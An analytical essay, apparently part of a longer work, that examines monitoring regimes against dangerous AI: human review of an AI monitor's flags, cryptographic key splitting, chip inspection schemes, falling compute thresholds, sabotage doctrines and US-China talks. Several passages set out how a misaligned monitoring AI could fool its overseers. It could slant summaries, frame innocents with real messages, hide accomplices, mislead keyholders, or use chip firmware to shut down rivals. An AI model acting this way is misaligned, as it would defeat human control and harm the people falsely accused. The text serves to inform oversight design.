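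Systems can fail together without communicating at all. Suppose two analysis systems each have a chance p of concealing a particular plot, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Then

chance that both conceal it = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 1 per cent and the failures are independent, both systems conceal the plot one time in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.5, they both do so about one time in 200, which is 50 times as often. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so some correlation is likely. A government could reduce the correlation by using systems of very different designs, but most capable systems available now are LLMs.

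### Eight million cases a day

People could review every flag before anyone acted on it. With the error rates assumed earlier, the monitor would raise about eight million flags in one round of testing. If it ran a round every day and each flag took 15 minutes to review, the work would take two million hours a day, or 250,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends would raise the number to about 350,000. That is less than four times as many people as the Stasi employed, for a population 500 times as large. At 50,000 dollars each, they would cost 17.5 billion dollars a year, or under 2 per cent of the cost of Bostrom's neck tags.

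Reviewing the monitor's flags would be extremely dull. Suppose 8,000 people a year began plotting and the monitor flagged 99 per cent of them once each. A reviewer handling 32 cases a day would see a real plotter about once in 46 years. Many reviewers would retire without seeing one, and it would be hard to keep reading each file as though it might be the exception. In practice, reviewers would probably learn to follow the software's recommendation, so the software would be making the decisions.

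The reviewers would also see only what the system showed them. Gwern credits the AI safety writer Stuart Armstrong with the point that an AI's summary of a plan might leave out a serious drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible. A reviewer with 15 minutes cannot read ten years of messages, so some part of the monitor has to choose which ones to show. A misaligned monitor could make a case against an innocent official using only real messages.

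Some of the monitor's claims would be fairly easy to check. An inspector could check a report of anthrax in a certain freezer by opening the freezer, but to check a report that a laboratory is harmless, the inspector would have to search everything in it. Nearly all of the monitor's judgements would be reports of harmlessness, because it would clear almost everybody every day, and those cases would never reach a reviewer.

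Overseers could audit people whom the monitor had cleared, choosing them at random so that the monitor could not influence the selection. Auditing a million people a day at 15 minutes each would take another 31,250 reviewers. If the monitor were shielding ten accomplices among eight billion people, the auditors would draw one of them about once in 800 days, and would still have to recognise the accomplice from records that the monitor might have altered. Random audits are therefore a poor way to catch a few accomplices whom the monitor is deliberately hiding, although they are a good way to estimate how many ordinary plotters it misses.

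As AI improves, human reviewers may also contribute less. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, they at first improved on the programs' choices. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. This would be a strong reason to remove the reviewers if only accuracy mattered, but a reviewer might also prevent a takeover by refusing to approve, for example, the arrest of a parliament.

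### Letting the monitor see less

Bostrom's structured transparency would limit what the monitor, and the people who use it, can learn. Cryptography can already do some of this. Suppose one company has a list of people who bought incubators and another has a list of people who ordered suspicious DNA. With private set intersection, the two can find the names on both lists without showing each other the rest. SecureDNA, a service for companies that make DNA to order, uses related methods to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. The service doesn't learn what the customer ordered, and the company doesn't see the list.

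A check like this might catch Tomas, the student who ordered parts of a virus, without anyone reading his messages, because somebody knew in advance what to look for. A monitor that has to recognise an unfamiliar weapon can't have every search specified in advance, and would need to browse people's data. A system or a person would also have to look at Tomas's life in much more detail to find out whether he is making a vaccine. So these methods suit a limited search for known dangers much better than they suit the High-tech Panopticon.

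Cryptography can also prevent any one person from opening the files alone. In a standard method for dividing a key, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder knows one other point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two keyholders can draw it and find the key, but one alone learns nothing about the key. With a more complicated curve, the designers can make finding the key require more keyholders, such as any five of nine.

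If each keyholder independently has a chance p of wrongly agreeing to a request, the chance that at least k out of n do so is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. If p is 20 per cent, requiring five keyholders out of nine brings the chance down to about 2 per cent. But if all nine read the same misleading summary from the monitor, they may all be taken in together, and the chance could be as high as 20 per cent again. The keyholders would therefore need independent information about the request, and a monitor with good person models would know which of them were easiest to persuade. It would also help to keep each keyholder's share of the key on a device with no network connection, because a monitor that could break into computers might otherwise collect the shares itself.

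### Many institutions in place of one

Critch accepts Yudkowsky's point that a system strong enough to stop everyone else's dangerous AI is not safe. He concludes that no single laboratory, government or AI should try to do this, and that many institutions could each do part of the work instead. He calls this a pivotal process. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices is ready to disable computers that seem to be running rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Different states and companies would design and build the devices and install them in their own territory.

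Critch thinks this would be safer partly because a laboratory that plans to destroy its rivals' chips creates danger before it builds anything. The plan will frighten those rivals into racing to act first. The laboratory will also have to hire people who are willing to attack other companies and ignore national borders, and its own managers might reasonably worry about what such people would do to them. A gradual process run by many institutions causes less alarm, and the participants can stop if an early step goes badly. Critch claims that this process is safer and more practical than one actor trying alone, but not that it will succeed.

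In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky complains that the plan sounds gentle only because it is vague. He asks who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused to take part. Another commenter asks what happens when the system detects a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would mistakenly fire at a harmless computer. These are fair questions, and Critch deliberately sets aside whether his example would work. But Yudkowsky's complaint applies at least as much to a monitor run by one actor, which would have to coerce the same countries without having asked any of them to take part.

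The more serious doubt is whether enough countries would agree. Critics of Critch's approach point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The danger is easy to understand and few companies profit from the work, yet governments have never agreed on a worldwide ban. Turchin considers a smaller arrangement, in which two superpowers each have a powerful AI and keep each other in check. He thinks it might work as a kind of Nanny, though much less effectively than a single system, because each side would be tempted to rush to build a superintelligence.

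If many countries did take part, a misaligned monitor in one of them would have less reach, and the others' monitors could detect what it was doing. This advantage would largely disappear if the countries all bought their analysis software from the same company, because they would then in effect share one monitor.

Commenters in the same discussion disagree about whether such a system could be protected from hackers. One with a background in security maintains that some computers are effectively impossible to hack because they run fixed code, accept very few kinds of input, and compare their results with identical machines. Another replies that a detector of rogue AI could not be built this way, because it would have to take in large amounts of data from untrusted systems and receive constant updates as the threats changed. They may both be right about different parts of the monitor. The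 part that analyzes data has to be complicated, but the switch that releases a drone or fires a pulse emitter can be a simple machine that works only when several people turn physical keys.

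## Watching chips and data centres instead of people

Someone who mainly fears an AI built by somebody else could watch machines instead of people. Training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Only a few companies make those chips, and the data centres that hold them are big and use a great deal of electricity. A monitor that tracked this equipment could ignore nearly all of the world's eight billion people.

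Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent for monitoring AI chips. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so owning them doesn't show what a government plans to do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't secretly making weapons. AI chips pose a similar problem, because the same chips can train a model that designs vaccines or one that attacks computer networks.

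### Checking what a chip has trained

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and unusually detailed scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) It has three parts:

1. Each chip's firmware, its built-in software, briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware records a hash, a short code that in practice only that copy would produce.
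2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that the transcript really would have produced the copies.
3. Governments track every advanced chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would need a way to test a transcript with less. They would also have to test it without seeing the model or the data, because companies would refuse to reveal them.

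Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. They need to find only one chip from each forbidden run. If q is the share of all chips that hold evidence of the run, and p is the chance of detection the inspectors want, then

chips to inspect ≈ −ln(1 − p) / q

Shavit considers a run of 10²⁵ operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Over 30 days the run would occupy about 1,300 chips, and about 95 per cent of them would hold a snapshot. That makes q, the share of all chips that hold a snapshot, about 0.00012, so inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the whole world would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

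*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expands this into six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement, so a cheat would have to get past all six. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

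Some of that research has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world as evidence of what the chips were doing. It does not address undeclared chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips hidden in underwater data centres.

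*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, even assuming that states would try hard to cheat. Verifying some of them would require large investments in new equipment.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published a draft treaty the same year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of connected chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities.

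### How much of a global monitor this needs

Most of these measures need very little of what a global monitor needs.

| Measure | Which of the four capabilities it needs | Whether it needs a powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | None | No |
| Satellite images and power records | Live access to some sensors, but not to people's devices | No |
| Physical inspections | None | No |
| Chip logs and training transcripts | Access to AI chips | No, but nobody yet knows how to catch every fake transcript |
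| Tests of finished models | None | Perhaps, to find abilities that human testers would miss |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Some judgement of intent, which people can supply | No |
| National intelligence | Intrusion, and probably person models | Not necessarily, but agencies will want one |

Watching chips instead of people helps most by reducing the need to predict intent. Shavit points out that a training run meant to help society and one meant for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A limit on the size of training runs applies to both, so nobody has to work out what the builder wants. But a monitor that watches only chips would miss Tomas, the student who ordered parts of a virus.

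A misaligned AI that ran the chip registry and scheduled the inspections would know little beyond where the world's chips were. It might hide a forbidden run by sending inspectors elsewhere, though governments could prevent this by rolling dice to choose which chips to inspect.

The firmware is more dangerous, because it involves write access. Shavit's scheme only needs it to make copies, but firmware that can briefly freeze a chip could probably be made to stop it altogether. An AI that controlled firmware updates might then switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. This would help with one of the hardest parts of a takeover, finding computers that people can't shut down. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that only taps the traffic between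 chips would avoid most of this danger.

### Whether it would stay narrow

Supporters of hardware monitoring say it can leave ordinary people alone. Shavit's scheme covers specialised data-centre chips and exempts home computers, because policing what individuals do on their own machines would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Baker and colleagues limit theirs to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

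Critics reply that nobody has shown the private version works. Shavit presents a "high-level solution design" and says that if its open problems prove unsolvable, the guarantees will have to shrink. One of these problems is that people also use AI chips for work like climate modelling, which the firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 are also outside the scheme, and many lack the necessary security features.

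The critics also doubt that governments would choose the least intrusive version even if it worked. A government might find it easier to demand full access to a company's computers than to wait for the necessary cryptography. And if AI comes to do most of the world's important thinking, whoever decides which AIs may exist would have extraordinary power over people, even if no official ever read anyone's messages.

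Recent American export controls lend some support to the fear that monitoring will spread. The controls originally applied to chip sales, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends them to data centres anywhere that would rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the threshold is equal to about 750 H100s and that data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The government had a sensible reason for extending the controls, since a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent them instead. But the same reasoning would justify extending the controls again if companies started renting just under the threshold or through individuals.

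This is still far less intrusive than putting cameras round people's necks, and 750 chips are far more than any hobbyist owns. The critics' case would be fairly weak if the threshold could stay where it is.

### Why the limit has to fall

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at L₀ has to fall to

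L₀ / gᵗ

after t years to keep the same ability out of reach.

Estimates of g vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that it was about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later analysis that combined many benchmarks, put it at roughly 6.

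The table uses a limit of 10²⁵ operations and assumes that an H100 runs continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs use less than half of that capacity, so they would need two or three times as many chips.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit after five years | H100s that could reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 3,900 |
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 200 |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²² | 16 |
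| Fourfold | 10²² | 4 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1, in 15 days |

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home car chargers, so satellites would not detect them. At two dollars per chip-hour, the forbidden run would cost about 23,000 dollars after five years if the computing it needs fell threefold each year, and about 700 dollars if it fell sixfold. A limit that at first affected a few giant companies would therefore affect university departments and small firms within five years, and perhaps individuals.

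Inspections would become much harder too. With a threefold fall, Shavit's formula gives about 56,000 inspectors instead of 232, checking nearly half of the world's chips every month. With a sixfold fall, sampling no longer makes sense. Checking all 10 million chips every month would take 120,000 inspectors and still miss most forbidden runs. Such a run would take only about five days on one of the fast chips in Shavit's example. Each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, so it would have only a 39 per cent chance of saving one during the run. More frequent snapshots would help, but would also slow everybody's work.

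Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of enriched uranium a bomb requires doesn't fall threefold every year.

A forbidden run can also be spread across many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model, INTELLECT-1, on chips spread across three continents and linked by the internet. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of 6 × 10²² operations. That is tiny compared with the largest runs, but more than the five-year limit at a threefold fall. To detect this run, inspectors would have had to find a few chips in each of many places and realise that they were all working on the same model.

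There are two good replies to this argument. The first is that the limit could fall more slowly once it was low. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, and concluded that small models have improved far more slowly than people had assumed. But the study covers progress up to 2023, and a new method might help small models more.

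Shavit also suggests that the most worrying runs may be those near the frontier, because society has had no time to adapt to the new abilities they produce. If defences improve as fast as attacks, a model that is dangerous now may be fairly harmless next year, and the limit could stay the same or even rise. This is plausible for hacking, since defenders can use the new models to repair their software, but less so for pathogens, because better computers don't make people immune to a virus. If there is a fixed level of ability at which an AI could take over by itself, the limit has to keep falling until people can build such an AI safely.

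MIRI's draft tries to slow the fall by banning research that would make training more efficient. This protects the chip limit, but it requires monitoring researchers as well as hardware, and watching chips was supposed to make monitoring people unnecessary. Somebody would have to find out whether a mathematician who says she works on weather forecasts is really improving the training of language models. She could work for long stretches with only a whiteboard, so a registry of chips would not reveal what she was doing. Monitors would have to watch thousands of people rather than billions, and interviews and whistleblowers might be enough.

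Shavit says that once a forbidden training run has produced a model, people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer chips. A hardware monitor therefore has to catch a forbidden run before the training ends. After that, only something much closer to a global monitor could find all the copies.

### Sabotage in place of inspection

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that needs no treaty. They expect that if a state seems about to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the great powers. A rival might first spy on a project, then hack its training runs, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Knowing this, each state would hold back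 from trying to dominate the others through AI.

The plan's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on agreement between governments that distrust each other. It also doesn't require finding every small cluster of chips, provided that only giant projects could give a state that much power.

But a state can't tell from satellite pictures whether a rival's AI is about to become dominant. It needs informers or intrusion to learn what is happening inside the data centre. In 2026 AI systems proved good at intrusion in tests, and intelligence agencies will presumably use them for it. Each great power would then have an AI with standing permission to break into the data centres that hold its rivals' most capable models. If that AI were misaligned, it could copy those models, alter them, or invent evidence of a breakthrough to provoke an attack on the only project able to compete with it.

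An inspection treaty reduces the need for intrusion but doesn't remove it. Inspectors can only check the sites they know about, so the intelligence layer that Baker and colleagues describe includes hacking and intercepted communications. They note that intelligence work may be possible without the other side's consent, but is more adversarial and harder for third parties to verify. States that allow inspections would have less reason to break into every data centre, and could use their spies only for suspicious cases.

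### Controls on DNA

Governments could monitor biological equipment much as a registry would track chips. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not just anyone could buy a machine that makes it. Governments could also require licences for amateur experiments and limit access to the most advanced instruments. The companies could screen orders with a service like SecureDNA, which doesn't need an AI that understands people or breaks into anything.

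These controls are most useful while a weapon is new. Bostrom expects some dangerous technologies to require special equipment and training at first, so for several years perhaps only experts in one type of laboratory could use them. Screening applicants for those laboratories could make a real difference, and the delay would give governments time to prepare something more lasting.

Like limits on computing power, controls on DNA become less effective as technology improves. Machines that make DNA are becoming smaller and easier to use, so more people may be able to make it without ordering from a company. AI can also help disguise an order. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design software could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening programs often missed them. The researchers and the programs' makers then developed a fix that caught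 most, but not all, of the variants likely to work.

Bostrom does not regard such measures as a general solution, since they would not stop his imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and batteries. But no such weapon is known to exist. While the known dangers still depend on rare chips and special laboratories, it seems reasonable to control the chips and laboratories first, even though the controls will not last for ever.

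### Where the talks between America and China stand

A worldwide limit on training would require at least the United States and China to agree. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI under the current American administration in September 2026. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced further talks and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

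Such a channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The other experts VOA interviewed also expected something modest rather than comprehensive rules for AI.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Donald Trump then met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China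 leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the American administration's new name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target.

Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Public accounts of the meeting mention no limit on training, registry of chips or inspections. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

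Chip tracking is progressing faster, but as a way for America to enforce its own export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on where advanced chips are. In March, the American semiconductor industry's trade group called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that some overseas data centres would have to use its tool to verify their chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

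*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export controls are a good place to test methods that a future treaty could use. Some of the methods it covers are fairly mild, such as checking whether a customer's stated use of its chips fits its line of business. Others are more invasive, such as auditing how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer. Testing methods this way would be useful, but knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is training, and China has little reason to welcome a system designed to keep chips away from it.

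The controls may also weaken the registry that a treaty would need. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors would have to track two supply chains, and a government they need to check would control one of them entirely.

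A serious accident could quickly make governments more willing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led even rivals to do so. Governments that waited for such a shock could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly soon afterwards, but they would not have reliable chip logs or network taps unless somebody had already spent years developing them.
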